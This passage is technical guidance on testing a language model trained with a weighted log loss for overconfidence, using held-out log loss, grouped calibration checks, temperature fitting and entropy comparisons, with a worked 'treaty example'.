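Before training, a developer can test the weights by computing, at a few hundred positions, the weight that each of the 20 most likely next tokens would get if it were the target. If these weights differ at any position, the weighted log loss fails the expected-weight test, unless another term compensates, as in the censored score. If the weights depend on later text, swapping tokens doesn't work, and the developer has to compare the tokens' average weights after common contexts. The developer can also check in the code whether gradients flow through the weights.

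After training, the best single check is the unweighted log loss on held-out text. The comparison should include the original model and a model fine-tuned on the same data with unweighted log loss, since ordinary fine-tuning can also cause overconfidence.

Calibration error should then be measured separately where names are likely and where they are not. Positions should be sorted by the original model's total probability for names, because that depends only on the context. Sorting them by whether a name actually came next would repeat the forecaster's dilemma and make even a perfect model look badly calibrated in both groups. In the treaty example, a perfect model always gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, but "Paris" comes next at 71% of the positions followed by a name and at none of the others.

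Within each group, the total probability the model assigns to names should, on average, equal the share of positions where a name comes next. Comparing the two catches errors that the expected calibration error (ECE) can miss. In the treaty example, with a weight of 5 on names, the total is 0.92 but the share is 0.70.

If the best-fitting temperature is above 1, the predictions are probably too sharp, while a temperature of 1 is consistent with calibration. David Cox proposed essentially this test in 1958, as Mattei and Loureiro recount. A quicker version compares the average entropy of the predictions with their log loss. The two are equal at the best temperature. In the treaty example with α = 0.5, the entropy is 0.85 and the log loss is 1.09, which indicates overconfidence.

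*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) makes a similar comparison on text the model has written itself, where the result can differ greatly. In base models, entropy rose above the log loss as a text got longer, because small errors led to stranger contexts and more errors. Sharpening can therefore improve long texts even when it makes each next-token prediction worse, so a developer should check held-out human text and generated text separately.

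If the log loss has risen, the last step is to test whether a correction would be enough. The developer can use half of the held-out text to fit a temperature together with a constant to subtract from the names' scores, then measure the log loss on the other half. If it falls to the level of the model trained with plain log loss, the correction may be enough. If it stays higher, or if confident and uncertain contexts need very different temperatures, the remaining options are to train further with a proper loss or return to an earlier checkpoint.
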